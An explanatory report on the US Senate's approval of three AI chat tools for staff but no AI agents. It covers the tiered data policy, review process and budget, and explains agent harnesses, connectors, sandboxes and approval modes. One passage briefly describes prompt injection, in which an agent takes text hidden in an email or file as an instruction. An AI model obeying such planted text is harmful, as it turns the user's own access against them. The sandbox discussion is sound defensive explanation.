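# The US Senate's limits on AI tools for its staff, reported by NPR in September 2026

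## What NPR reported and who makes the Senate's technology rules

The United States Senate runs its computer systems separately from the House of Representatives, and an elected officer, the sergeant at arms, decides which software may handle the Senate's data. In 2026 that officer approved three AI chatbots for Senate staff, but not AI agents, which are newer products that can open files, send messages and work through a long job with little supervision. Eric McDaniel (2026) reported on this gap in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, published by the American public radio network NPR on 23 September.

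McDaniel obtained an internal communication that the sergeant at arms sent to Senate staff in the spring. It lists three products that staff can use at no cost to their offices: Microsoft Copilot Chat, Gemini Chat (Google's chatbot, which comes with its Workspace office software) and ChatGPT Enterprise (which OpenAI sells to organizations). McDaniel wrote that the sergeant at arms had not authorized any of the more advanced tools, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork.

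A model is a trained AI system that produces text or actions. A chat tool is a product built around a model, in which a person types a request, supplies any documents, and reads the reply. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions without a person directing each step. The sergeant at arms, Jennifer Hemingway, has used the example of booking plane tickets: a chat tool can draft an email asking someone to book a flight, while an agent can book it.

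So the Senate's limits depend on the product, not necessarily on how capable the model is. NPR points out that agentic tools can run on models of varying cost and capability. A company can also use the same model in a chat window and in an agent. Senate aides lack the connection between the model and everything else on the computer.

### What the report rests on

The evidence behind the NPR story varies in strength. The strongest comes from the document itself: the names of the three chat tools, the fact that offices pay nothing for them, and a sentence, discussed below, about what AI platforms can access on the Senate network.

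McDaniel reports, without citing a source, that no agent has approval, which is consistent with the public record. Hemingway (2026), in *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*, told a Senate appropriations subcommittee on 22 April that her office had approved three generative AI platforms for use with Senate data. She said her office would review agents, among other things, in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The motive that NPR gives, an "apparent effort to balance innovation with risk", is the reporter's inference, as the word "apparent" indicates.

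Two claims come from anonymous staffers who did not have permission to discuss cybersecurity policy publicly. A Senate staffer said that the chamber was vetting advanced tools for specific uses, but gave no timeline. This is consistent with Hemingway's plan, although her testimony described a review that had not yet begun. A House staffer said that House rules set out permitted uses and that tools from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are approved there for various scenarios. A named source, Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, also told Tews (2026) in an interview for *Can Congress Use AI?* that the House had approved Claude and the Senate had not. But Claude is the name of Anthropic's chatbot and part of the name of its coding agent, so neither Wilson's statement nor the House staffer's establishes that House staff may use agents.

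The people NPR quotes by name mostly offer opinions on the policy rather than information about what it contains. Adam Kovacevich runs Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology industry group, and Daniel Schuman runs the American Governance Institute, a think tank concerned with how government institutions work. Both think security is not the main reason for the Senate's slowness. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, is closer to a firsthand source. He told a technology news show that the Senate currently "prohibits us from integrating outside systems into the Senate's". His office did not answer when NPR asked what technology powers "Albert", its AI staffer, and whether Albert complies with the rules.

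NPR sent questions to the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, and a committee spokesperson replied with a statement. The spokesperson said the policies "protect Senate data and include stronger security and contractual requirements", and that offices should have AI tools subject to adequate safety checks, but did not address the details of the policy. The House's Chief Administrative Officer, whose office oversees AI use in that chamber, did not immediately reply. NPR's story carries no comment from the Senate sergeant at arms. That office also left questions unanswered when FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* covered the chatbot approvals in March, including a request to describe how approval works.

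### Who decides

The sergeant at arms is an unusual official to be in charge of software policy. As the Senate's chief law enforcement and protocol officer, the sergeant at arms escorts the president on official visits, keeps the gavel, and can compel absent senators to come to the chamber for a quorum. The duties have grown since the 1790s and now include supplying the chamber's computers and protecting its "hardware, network, and data", according to the U.S. Senate's *Office of the Sergeant at Arms and Doorkeeper*. Senators elect the officer. They chose Hemingway on 3 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Sergeant at Arms and Doorkeeper* (2025).

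One of the office's four main units, the Office of the Chief Information Officer, does the technical work. It builds and runs the Senate's networks and handles information security, and it approved the three chat tools. In practice, its staff answer aides' questions about whether a product is allowed.

The Senate Rules Committee oversees the sergeant at arms and also makes technology rules. Its *U.S. Senate Internet Services and Technology Resources Usage Rules* (2015) predate chatbots by years but still apply. They limit Senate technology to official business and minimal personal use. They also let the committee itself order an office to stop using an outside website that might threaten the Senate network until the risk is reduced to a level the committee accepts. The Appropriations Committee is also involved because it provides the money. Hemingway asked it for $2.8 million to keep funding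 AI licenses after fiscal year 2026.

Party control affects who holds these posts. An archived Senate glossary entry, *sergeant at arms*, says the Senate elects this officer after the majority party's conference makes a nomination. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026), a law firm's analysis from 8 November, forecast that Democrats would control both chambers from January 2027, with several races and certifications still pending. A new majority would lead the Rules Committee and could nominate a new sergeant at arms. The election result does not show whether it would want a different policy on agents.

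The last layer of rules comes from individual offices. The March notice that approved the chat tools requires staff to follow both a Senate-wide AI policy and any policy their own office has adopted. These office policies vary widely. Wilson told Tews that some members of Congress have banned AI from their offices completely, and that the technology offices in both chambers prefer to let members decide how much AI use they are comfortable with among their own staff. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, allows AI with limits, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Her staff may use it to streamline their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. They must take training and may not upload personal information about constituents or the senator, and the office carries out unannounced spot checks.

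Offices seem to be free only to add restrictions. Under section 2.4 of the 2015 rules, each office has "sole responsibility" for applying and complying with the security guidelines that the sergeant at arms writes. A senator can therefore forbid ChatGPT, but has no evident power to approve Claude Code for Senate data. Under the same section, the office is also responsible for noticing when its staff ignore the guidelines.

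Senate aides with security clearances who work with classified information must already follow strict protocols. It was unclear how these aides should treat the new chatbots, according to *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, The Spokesman-Review's reprint of the New York Times story that first reported the approvals. A spokesperson for the Democrats on the Intelligence Committee declined to discuss the question, citing security.

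### How far the restriction reaches

NPR reports that the sergeant at arms has "not currently authorized" advanced AI tools. This is weaker but more accurate than the story's second sentence, which describes senators and their staff as "barred from using all but the most basic AI tools". A ban would mean that someone had considered agents and rejected them. The Senate keeps a list of approved products that doesn't include agents, and the responsible office has told Congress that it plans to examine them. Neither Hemingway's testimony nor the NPR story mentions a decision to reject Codex, Claude Code or Cowork.

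Senate aides can't use a tool with Senate data today, whether it is banned or missing from the approved list. To lift a ban, an official has to reverse a decision, probably with some explanation, whereas adding a product to the list takes an ordinary approval, like those the three chat tools received in March.

The phrase "three chat tools" also needs a small correction, because no one gets all three for free. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces the March notice in full. Copilot Chat comes with the Senate's existing Microsoft contract and is open to every employee. The sergeant at arms also pays for one license per person, for either Gemini or ChatGPT. Hemingway described the same arrangement to the appropriators in April. It is unclear whether an office that wants both can buy the second from its own budget.

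The public record is unclear on personal devices. The 2015 rules define Senate technology resources to include hardware and software that the Senate or one of its offices owns, manages, leases or otherwise provides. The definition also includes handheld devices and tablets, including "dual use" devices, which a limited ethics exception allows people to use for both official and campaign work. It does not list laptops that aides buy privately, but the list is expressly not exhaustive.

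The AI approvals work differently because they apply to data. The March notice clears three platforms "for use with Senate data", and the natural reading is that the limit applies wherever that data is used. On that reading, an aide who pastes an unpublished draft bill into a personal Claude account at home has put Senate data on a platform without approval, whoever owns the laptop, but could still have an agent plan a holiday on the same laptop. It is less clear whether the limit applies when an aide uses a personal agent at home to collect published votes and news articles for a hearing memo. That work involves no Senate system and arguably no Senate data, at least until the memo exists. The Senate's AI policy may well cover this case, but FedScoop reported that the policy is not public.

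People inside Congress are unsure of the rules as well. One Republican aide told The Washington Post about loading years of text messages and phone contacts into a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters, and admitted to not knowing exactly what the rules permit. The Post did not say whether the aide works in the House or the Senate, so the story isn't evidence that anyone in the Senate broke the rules.

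### The sentence about drives and email

According to NPR, the sergeant at arms's rules state that AI platforms "cannot independently access" the Senate's internal drives, shared folders, email, chats on Microsoft Teams (a workplace messaging program), or anything else on its systems. "Cannot" could mean either that the platforms are not allowed to access these things or that they are not able to.

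If it means "are not allowed to", the line is a general prohibition. It would apply to any AI product, including those the Senate has yet to consider, and would rule out most of what makes an agent useful in an office. Even if the sergeant at arms approved Cowork, staff still could not let it search their mail until somebody changed the rule. NPR presents the line this way, and McDaniel had the document. Moreno's complaint about a prohibition on integrating outside systems also supports this reading.

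If it means "are not able to", the line describes how the Senate has set up the approved chatbots, which have access only to what a person gives them. The agents would then be off limits only because nobody has approved them. If the sergeant at arms later connected an approved tool to Senate mailboxes, the line would be out of date, but no one would have broken a rule.

The March notice supports this second reading. In the copy that FedScoop obtained, Copilot "does not search internal drives, shared folders, email, Teams chats" or other Senate resources "on its own". The items come in the same order, but there the words clearly describe how Copilot works. They follow a reassurance that Copilot has no access to Senate data unless a person shares it in a prompt. The wording strongly suggests that someone took the March sentence about one product and widened it to cover all three. This is a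 guess, and whoever widened the sentence could also have meant to turn it into a rule.

NPR was probably quoting something later than the March notice. The text that 404 Media published as the full memo does not contain NPR's sentence, and it calls Google's product "Google Workspace with Gemini Chat", where NPR has "Gemini Chat for Google Workspace Enterprise Plus". According to the March notice, more information about the Gemini and ChatGPT licenses would come within thirty days, so a follow-up in April would fit NPR's "in the spring". But NPR attributes the access line to "the rules from the sergeant at arms" and does not explicitly place it in the spring communication, so the line may instead come from the unpublished AI policy, in which case "cannot" is more likely to be an order. NPR has dated its document only to the spring, and neither the sergeant at arms nor the Rules Committee has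 publicly said which meaning of "cannot" is right.

The sentence was probably first written to describe the chatbots. Moreno may still be right, because the prohibition he complained about could be elsewhere in the Senate's rules. Either way, no AI agent currently has permission to read a Senate inbox.

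## How a tool becomes authorized for Senate data

Before an agent could read a Senate inbox, the sergeant at arms would have to authorize it for that purpose. Each authorization covers one product, for one kind of data, under a contract between the Senate and the seller. The approval of ChatGPT Enterprise, for instance, doesn't extend to OpenAI's Codex, and it doesn't seem to cover an aide's personal ChatGPT subscription. The March notice, as published by 404 Media, approves ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Chat only "with the assignment of a Senate license".

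### From "moderate" risk to two tiers

The Senate allowed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing AI chat in 2023. It rated all three chatbots a "moderate" risk, according to FedScoop, and staff could use them only for research and evaluation, or with non-sensitive data. So an aide could test how well Bard summarized a published report, but couldn't give it the office's own files.

The Senate hasn't published its reasons for that limit, but House guidance from the same period gives a good idea of them. *Unleashing Efficiency*, a 2023 guide for congressional offices from the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, reproduces a House Digital Service warning that staff should treat anything they share with a chatbot as a public release. The AI companies' privacy policies were broad, and a chatbot might later repeat parts of a draft bill to a stranger.

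In October 2025 the sergeant at arms issued an AI policy for the whole Senate. Hemingway told the appropriators that her office had also set up an AI Governance Board to provide "structured oversight, strategic direction, and risk management". She did not name its members. The policy has two tiers, Tier 1 for non-sensitive Senate data and Tier 2 for official Senate data. The public knows about them only because Aubrey Wilson, whose POPVOX Foundation has reviewed internal documents from both chambers, described them to FedScoop.

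Tier 1 looks a lot like the 2023 permission. Tier 2 seems to be new, because it lets a product qualify for use with the material offices work on. The first products to reach Tier 2 were the three chat tools the chief information officer approved in March 2026, about five months after the policy came out. Hemingway said her office approved them with the board's support, but it is unclear from this whether the board can block a product or only gives advice.

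All three suppliers in the March notice were already on the 2023 list, though Google had since renamed Bard as Gemini and Microsoft had renamed its chatbot Copilot. The notice let staff enter more sensitive material into workplace versions of chatbots they could already try.

### What the contract adds

Staff could open Copilot on the day of the notice because appropriators had already agreed to pay for Microsoft licenses for Senate offices in fiscal year 2026. They had to wait for Gemini and ChatGPT licenses.

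The notice gives security assurances for Copilot but not for Gemini or ChatGPT. According to the text in 404 Media, Copilot runs in Microsoft's "secure government cloud" and meets federal and Senate cybersecurity requirements. The text also says that what staff type into Copilot stays in that environment, under the same controls as other Senate data. The notice may leave out the other two only because Copilot was ready to use and they weren't, but outsiders know very little about how Gemini and ChatGPT handle Senate data.

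A customer can use its contract to stop a company from training models on what its staff type, or to limit how long the company keeps it. The Senate has not made public whether its contracts do either. The Rules Committee spokesperson who answered McDaniel mentioned contractual requirements without describing any. OpenAI and Google did not respond to FedScoop's questions about the usage agreements, and Microsoft declined to comment.

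The price is unclear too. In March, several AI companies were selling federal agencies a year's access to their tools for a dollar or less through OneGov, a purchasing program run by the General Services Administration. FedScoop could not tell from the notice whether Congress had a similar deal. Hemingway's request for $2.8 million suggests that the Senate expects to pay more than a token price from fiscal year 2027, though the first year could still be cheap.

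POPVOX's *expenditure trend scan*, a search of partial Senate spending data up to 31 March 2026, found no payments under names such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Copilot. POPVOX warns that this doesn't prove the Senate isn't using AI tools. The result is weak evidence because Copilot Chat is part of a larger Microsoft contract, and in March the office was still preparing to hand out the other licenses.

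### A bill, a draft and a letter

Suppose a health policy aide wants a chatbot to summarize three documents. The Senate has not published examples of what belongs in each tier, so placing them takes some guesswork.

The first document is the text of a bill that anyone can read on Congress's website. It isn't sensitive, so a Tier 1 tool should be enough, and the aide could probably have pasted it into ChatGPT in 2023. But the aide's question is also data. If the aide adds that the senator privately plans to oppose the bill unless section 4 changes, the request includes unpublished information that would be valuable to a lobbyist, so the whole request probably belongs in Tier 2.

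The second is a draft bill that the office hasn't released. It is official Senate data and hard to call non-sensitive. Under the 2023 rules, the aide should have kept it out of every chatbot. Since March 2026, the aide can enter it into Copilot Chat, or into Gemini or ChatGPT, whichever the aide has a Senate license for, as long as the office's own policy allows it. The aide can't enter it into a product that has only Tier 1 approval.

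The third is a letter from a constituent who describes a cancer diagnosis and asks for help with a Medicare claim. Constituents' letters are official Senate data, so the March approvals would seem to cover this one too. But the Senate's policy also advises staff not to enter personally identifiable information into AI tools, according to a POPVOX Foundation review that The Spokesman-Review described. That advice is about what a document contains, and it seems to apply even to products whose tier allows them to handle official data.

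"Advises" is weaker than "forbids", and the policy's exact wording is not public. The aide could remove the constituent's name, address and Medicare number before pasting the letter, but a mention of a rare cancer and a small town might still identify the constituent. Asking the chatbot a general question about Medicare appeals, without including the letter, would be safer.

The policy gives the same advice about physical security information. The term could cover documents that look harmless, such as a senator's travel schedule, but it isn't clear how broadly the Senate defines it.

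### What outsiders can learn about the criteria

The public knows that the policy has two tiers, that a board helps oversee AI, and that Copilot met certain cybersecurity requirements, which the notice does not identify. Hemingway's cybersecurity team does some of the checking. She told a Senate subcommittee in April that the team was "conducting risk assessments" on AI tools, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing*.

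Wilson complained to FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or "what it takes to be approved". It isn't clear whether a company can apply on its own or needs an office to ask for its product, whether the reviewers explain a refusal, or how long they usually take. Wilson (2026) says in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that House authorizations that take more than a year are "not uncommon". There is no comparable public figure for the Senate. The five months between the Senate's policy and its first Tier 2 approvals are a poor estimate of review time, because the office may have started looking at those products long before October 2025.

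Senate staff, unlike the public, can see the AI policy and a page about AI on Webster, the Senate's internal website. But Wilson told Tews that people on Capitol Hill are confused about which tools are approved in which chamber, and that the technology offices have provided little training. Hemingway's testimony, however, mentions training from the Senate's Joint Office of Training and Development, including a self-paced online course. Both accounts could be right if few staff have taken the course.

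There is a reasonable case for keeping the details of the Senate's security tests private, because they could help attackers. Hemingway testified that attackers had successfully targeted some legislative branch organizations over the past year. The case for withholding the names of approved products is weaker, and Hemingway named three of them in open testimony. Wilson objects that without a list, outsiders can't hold the chambers to account or compare them with executive agencies, which publish much more about how they govern AI.

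### Why Claude is not on the list

Wilson told Tews in June that the House had cleared Claude and the Senate had not, and The Washington Post reported the same in August. Neither Wilson nor the Post gave a reason, and neither the sergeant at arms nor Anthropic seems to have explained it publicly. Claude may be among the products under review, or the sergeant at arms's office may have reviewed and rejected it. Outsiders can't tell which without a list of pending and rejected tools.

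Claude's absence isn't new, since it wasn't among the three chatbots that FedScoop named from 2023 either.

The two chambers' approvals may also mean different things. Roll Call, citing POPVOX Foundation's review of internal policies, reported that the House had "conditionally approved" Claude Pro, a subscription that individuals can buy, along with ChatGPT Pro. House guidance generally keeps sensitive information out of AI tools, so the House's approval of Claude may be closer to the Senate's Tier 1 than to its Tier 2. If so, the House may have set an easier test for a more limited use, rather than trusting Claude with material that the Senate refused to give it.

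Approval of the chatbot wouldn't cover Anthropic's agents in any case.

### Forty reviews and one data scientist

Hemingway testified in April that more than 40 reviews of additional AI tools were in progress. According to Roll Call, she hopes the approved list will expand. The number of reviews is hard to compare with the three approvals because Hemingway did not name the tools or say how long any had been waiting. Some may need only Tier 1 approval, and reviewing a transcription program presumably takes less work than reviewing an agent.

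Hemingway's budget request doesn't look like an attempt to clear the review queue quickly. It includes $2.8 million for AI licenses, which is about 0.7 percent of the $400.6 million she requested for the year and about an eighth of the increase over fiscal year 2026. That money pays for access to tools, so that offices can spend their own money on other technology, but it doesn't pay for reviewing the tools. Hemingway also asked for 44 new positions, none of them specifically for reviewing AI tools. Seventeen are for mail carriers and doorkeepers, ten are for consultants who would help protect senators, and only one, a data scientist, has a description that mentions AI. The office may already have enough reviewers, or it may plan to move people from other work.

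The data scientist would lead the development of an on-site model, which would run on the Senate's own computers. Hemingway said on-site models would let offices use AI "without having to access the cloud". This would be useful for material like the unpublished draft bill, because the text would never reach an outside company, and the Senate would depend much less on a company's promises about storage and training. The Senate already runs its own data centers.

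However, somebody has to buy suitable hardware, maintain the model and replace it as better ones appear, which is a lot of work for one data scientist. In March, Wilson urged House appropriators not to fund custom AI models through slow, multi-year purchases, because the commercial market moves faster than the contracts and the models would be out of date by the time they were delivered. She was not discussing the Senate's plan, and Hemingway did not say whether the Senate would build a custom model or install an existing one. Her warning is much less relevant if the Senate installs a model that it can easily replace.

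Running a model on-site would keep Senate data away from the model's maker, but it wouldn't make the model safe to use as an agent. An agent with access to a mailbox could still send a message to the wrong person.

Hemingway has also restarted an online working group on AI that is open to all Senate staff. Its more than 300 members, from 78 Senate offices, share what has and hasn't worked and document what their offices need from AI. The sergeant at arms can learn from the group which products staff want, although nothing in the testimony suggests that the group votes on approvals. The membership is decent evidence of interest across the chamber but weaker evidence of use, since staff can join out of curiosity or because their boss asked them to.

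### The plan to review agents

For fiscal year 2027, Hemingway planned to review AI agents that can perform tasks for users "across existing platforms". Her office would also evaluate AI features that companies have added to software the Senate already supports.

This second plan could matter as much as the first. A company can add agent features to a program that staff already use, and they may first see them as a new button after an update. Copilot already appears as a sidebar in Word and Excel, according to the March notice. If Microsoft gave that sidebar the power to search a mailbox and send replies, the product would keep its name but would no longer be the one the Senate examined. An authorization that covers a product therefore needs a rule about when an update requires a new review. The Senate may have such a rule, but it hasn't published one.

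NPR's story came out about a week before the fiscal year began, so the office was not behind on the schedule it had given Congress. Hemingway gave no month for the start or end of the review, and the fiscal year runs until 30 September 2027, so the office could begin in summer 2027 and still keep to its plan. The review could also end in a refusal, or in approval for a few narrow uses. Senator Moreno, who wants to connect outside systems to the Senate's, said in September that he hoped the Senate would do this in 2027, McDaniel reported. That roughly fits Hemingway's timetable, but it isn't a commitment from her office.

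### Decisions since September 2026

There seem to be no public reports since September of another Tier 2 approval or of the review of agents starting. This is only weak evidence that neither has happened, because the Senate doesn't publish its list, and the March approvals became public through an internal memo that reporters obtained.

On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its fiscal year 2027 bill for the legislative branch, with an explanatory statement. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) put the total at roughly $5.3 billion, excluding money that goes only to the House. Neither the committee's announcement nor the article mentions the $2.8 million requested for AI licenses. That isn't surprising for so small an item, and it doesn't show whether the appropriators agreed to the request.

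The bill is also a long way from becoming law. Republican appropriators released it as a draft, without the usual committee session to amend and vote on it, because the committee had failed to agree on overall spending levels earlier in the year. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December 2026. Heller reported that appropriators hoped to finish some of the year's twelve spending bills by then and use another stopgap to postpone the rest until the next Congress.

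An unrelated dispute over the budget of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates how the executive branch spends money, could delay funding for Senate chatbots. The legislative branch bill, the smallest of the twelve annual spending bills and usually among the least controversial, covers both. In May, the House Appropriations Committee voted for a version that would cut the office's budget by 25 percent, while the Senate draft would raise it by nearly 6 percent.

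Staff would probably keep the chatbots during a delay, because stopgap laws normally continue funding at about the previous year's level and the sergeant at arms was already providing licenses in fiscal year 2026. A delay is more likely to hold up new spending, since agencies usually can't count on an increase until a full-year bill passes. The data scientist's position is one of the increases Hemingway requested, so the on-site model could be delayed even if the licenses continue. She did not attach a particular sum to the review of agents, and her office could presumably start it with its current staff.

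## The difference between a chat tool and an agent

Hemingway's office plans to review agents as a separate kind of product, and NPR makes a similar distinction. McDaniel calls the tools that Senate staff already have "basic", and calls Codex, Claude Code and Cowork "advanced". Those labels don't separate how capable the model is from what software surrounds it and what it has permission to access.

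A model's capability and its access can vary separately. A cheap, error-prone model connected to an entire mailbox would probably be more dangerous than the best model limited to a chat window, even though it is less advanced. NPR's contrast is mostly right about software and access but much less reliable about models.

### How an agent works through a task

A model on its own turns text into more text. To make an agent, a company writes a program around the model, which engineers often call a harness, to carry out actions specified in the model's output. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) explained how Codex's harness works.

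The harness first puts together one long text containing the user's request, some standing instructions, and a list of tools the model can call, such as a command line or a web search. The model then either writes a message to the user or requests a tool, for example to read a file. The model can't open the file itself, so the harness opens it, adds the contents to the end of the text, and sends the whole text back to the model. The model again either writes a message or requests another tool.

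This loop can go on for hundreds of rounds after a single request. It stops when the model writes a message instead of requesting a tool, and that message may be a finished answer or a question for the user. The model also plans inside the same loop. Codex has a tool that lets the model write a list of steps and update it along the way.

This design causes two practical problems. First, a model can take in only so much text at once, so when the text gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A detail from the third document may be lost by the time the agent reaches the fiftieth. Second, the same text holds both the user's request and everything the agent has read. This is one reason a model can mistake text hidden in an email or file for an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection.

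The agents NPR names are similar, though some are sold for programming and others for office work. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Cowork uses the same architecture as Claude Code, without the command-line window that programmers use. The software developer Simon Willison had already called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a tool for developers, because a program that can run commands can do almost anything on a computer.

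### Connectors, folders and approval prompts

An agent can act only through its tools. For office work, the most important ones are connectors, which link an AI product to another service such as Outlook or Google Drive. The user signs in to the service, and the agent gets some or all of that user's access. According to Anthropic's training material, Claude inherits the user's permissions, so it can't open a file that the user can't. This may not be much of a limit in a small Senate office, where a senior aide could have access to most of the office's information.

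Some connectors are read-only, and others can also make changes. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 could only read and search until July 2026. It can now draft and send email, manage calendars, and edit files in Microsoft's online storage, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. An organization's administrators must first turn these abilities on.

On the user's own computer, Cowork can read and change files only in folders the user has connected. When Codex runs on a user's computer, it can normally edit files only in the folder it is working in, and its commands have no network access unless someone turns it on.

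OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. The distinction matters for offices too, because a sandbox without network access still works when the user is tired or in a hurry, whereas an approval prompt only helps if someone reads it.

However, a sandbox has gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the commands Codex runs itself, but tools from outside connectors need their own safeguards. Similarly, an organization can restrict which websites Cowork's code may contact, but those restrictions don't apply to connectors or web search, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. If an agent has permission to send email through a connector, isolating its code won't stop it from sending the wrong email.

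Cowork has three approval settings:

- In Manual mode, Claude pauses for the user to allow or deny an action, unless the user has already given that tool standing permission.
- In Auto mode, an automated check reviews most actions in place of the user. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky ones.
- In Skip mode, nothing checks the actions, apart from tools that the user has set to "Always ask".

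Large organizations get stricter defaults. New tasks on Enterprise plans generally start in Manual mode, and administrators can remove Auto mode. Staff can't give a connector standing permission to make changes unless the organization allows it.

Some agents can begin work without anyone typing a request. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, can start a job when a new Gmail message arrives, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. Enterprise administrators have to enable this feature.

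Cowork has so many settings that "the Senate approved Cowork" could describe very different decisions. Cowork is a modest research assistant in Manual mode with one connected folder, but not in Skip mode with permission to send mail from a senator's account. A useful authorization would have to name the settings as well as the product.

### One hearing brief, done both ways

Suppose a committee aide has to brief a senator for a hearing on rural hospital closures. The aide has 60 documents in a shared folder, mostly reports and old testimony, and a year of office email with hospitals, agencies and constituents.

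With a chat tool, the aide opens the folder, decides which documents matter, and uploads them, probably in batches. The model summarizes each batch. The aide saves the summaries and looks for contradictions between the documents, or asks the model to find them.

Going through the email is more tedious. The aide searches Outlook for "hospital" and "closure", then for the names of particular hospitals, and reads the results. Perhaps thirty messages look useful. The aide takes out names and medical details, pastes the rest into the chat tool and asks for a draft. Then the aide checks the draft against the sources, copies it into Word, fixes the formatting and sends it to a supervisor.

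With a chat tool, the model does much of the reading and writes most of the first draft. The aide finds, chooses and moves the material, and also does a fair amount of the work that a harness would do in an agent.

With an agent, the aide connects the folder and the mailbox, then asks for a six-page brief with a source for every claim. The agent's first tool call lists the 60 files. It opens them in turn and keeps notes. The fourteenth document mentions a hospital in the senator's state, so the agent searches the mailbox for that name and finds a message in which the hospital's administrator disputes a figure from the ninth document. It reopens the ninth document, compares the two numbers and adds the disagreement to its notes. When it has finished reading, it writes the brief as a Word file and checks its citations against the sources.

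An aide could find the same disagreement with a chat tool, but would first have to suspect that the report and the email were related and paste both in.

The administrator may have written the email in confidence. The agent might ask before quoting it, or it might not. Either way, the aide still has to set the question, check the result, and decide whether anything in the brief would embarrass the senator.

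Choosing thirty messages for the chat tool was tedious, but it protected the office by keeping thousands of others away from the model. An agent that searches for "hospital" may open a constituent's letter about chemotherapy or a colleague's note about a medical absence. An administrator can limit the search to certain mail folders if the connector allows it, but someone has to choose those folders in advance.

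An agent's mistakes are also harder to notice. An aide who has gone through the mailbox by hand has some idea of what the brief leaves out. If an agent does the search and misses an important message, the brief may still look complete, and the aide has little reason to suspect otherwise.

### What the approved chat tools run on

A chat tool can use a model as new and capable as an agent's. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, GPT-6 Sol powers the standard GPT-6 options in Enterprise Chat, and GPT-6 Astra powers the "Pro" option. Both models are also available in Work and Codex. An aide asking ChatGPT about a bill could therefore be using the same model as a programmer whose agent is rewriting a database.

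An organization's administrators control which models its members see, and GPT-6 Astra was off by default for Enterprise customers when it launched. The Senate hasn't published its settings, so its staff may not have access to the model.

NPR's word "advanced" fits OpenAI's newest models. As of December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are available in Work and Codex, while regular Chat keeps its earlier models. The same was true of GPT-6.1 Terra in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. People who only have Chat are therefore using somewhat older but still recent models.

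The word "basic" fits Copilot Chat better. In spring 2026, Microsoft announced that Copilot for US government customers used GPT-5.1 for chat and GPT-5 for harder reasoning. Both are several versions behind what ChatGPT offers now, though Microsoft may have updated Copilot since. In August it began offering Claude models to customers in one of its government clouds, but only with the paid version of Copilot, not basic Copilot Chat, according to *Anthropic models coming to Microsoft 365 Copilot Government Community Cloud* (2026). Microsoft runs more than one government cloud, and the Senate's March notice doesn't identify which one the Senate uses.

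Even less is public about Gemini in the Senate. Neither the March notice nor NPR names the model behind it or the features that staff can use. Google also sells agents under the Gemini name. Wilson reports in *Keeping Pace*, her foundation's newsletter for congressional staff, that Pentagon employees used a version of Google's Agent Designer to build more than 103,000 semi-autonomous agents in about five weeks. The Senate approved "Gemini Chat", which suggests that its approval doesn't cover such agents.

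ChatGPT Enterprise is harder to classify because it now contains an agent. The Senate approved the product in March, and OpenAI added Work in July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes Work as an agent that can act across a user's apps and files, with Codex technology built in. Ordinary members of eligible Enterprise workspaces get Work unless an administrator turns it off, and Chat stays available either way.

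Senate staff may never have had Work. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT Enterprise that has passed FedRAMP, the federal program for assessing the security of cloud services. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API platform for FedRAMP*, that version supports only Chat mode and Work is "coming soon", although some of its customers can join a private preview. The Senate hasn't disclosed which version it bought. McDaniel's report that no agent is authorized suggests that Work is either disabled or prohibited, but the story gives Codex as its OpenAI example and doesn't mention Work.

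Anthropic has gone further in merging the two kinds of product. In September 2026 it began making Cowork's abilities available from any conversation, so users don't have to choose a mode. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, "Every conversation starts as a chat." Enterprise customers get this version only if they turn it on. If the Senate later approves Claude as a chat tool, it will have to decide whether staff can also use its other abilities.

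### How much the surrounding software matters

The software around a model affects the work even when the model stays the same. In an early version of Codex, for example, the user had to type a command to shorten a conversation that got too long. Codex now does this automatically past a set length, as Bolin describes. This is more convenient for an aide with 60 documents, but the aide may not notice that the agent is now working from a shortened version.

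A small mistake in the harness can also make an agent more expensive to run. Codex sends the whole text back to the model in every round, and OpenAI's servers can reuse their earlier computation only if the new text begins exactly as the old one did. When Codex first supported tools from outside connectors, a bug put those tools in an inconsistent order, so the servers had to repeat work even though the model was the same.

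Neither example measures how much a hearing brief would improve with better software. To find out, someone would have to give the same model the same documents in several harnesses and ask committee staff to judge the results. The comparison should also include a chat tool, where an aide fetches the documents and decides what to try next.

Scores on general tests of AI are a poor substitute for that comparison. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests reasoning by having a model work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles through trial and error. Each puzzle has a definite solution, and a wrong move usually does little harm. But two experienced aides could disagree about whether a hearing brief should mention the administrator's email, and a mistake could reach the senator or a reporter. ARC-AGI-3 also contains no confidential letters, so the sergeant at arms couldn't use even a perfect score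 to estimate how often a model would put a constituent's diagnosis in a brief.

### Cases near the line

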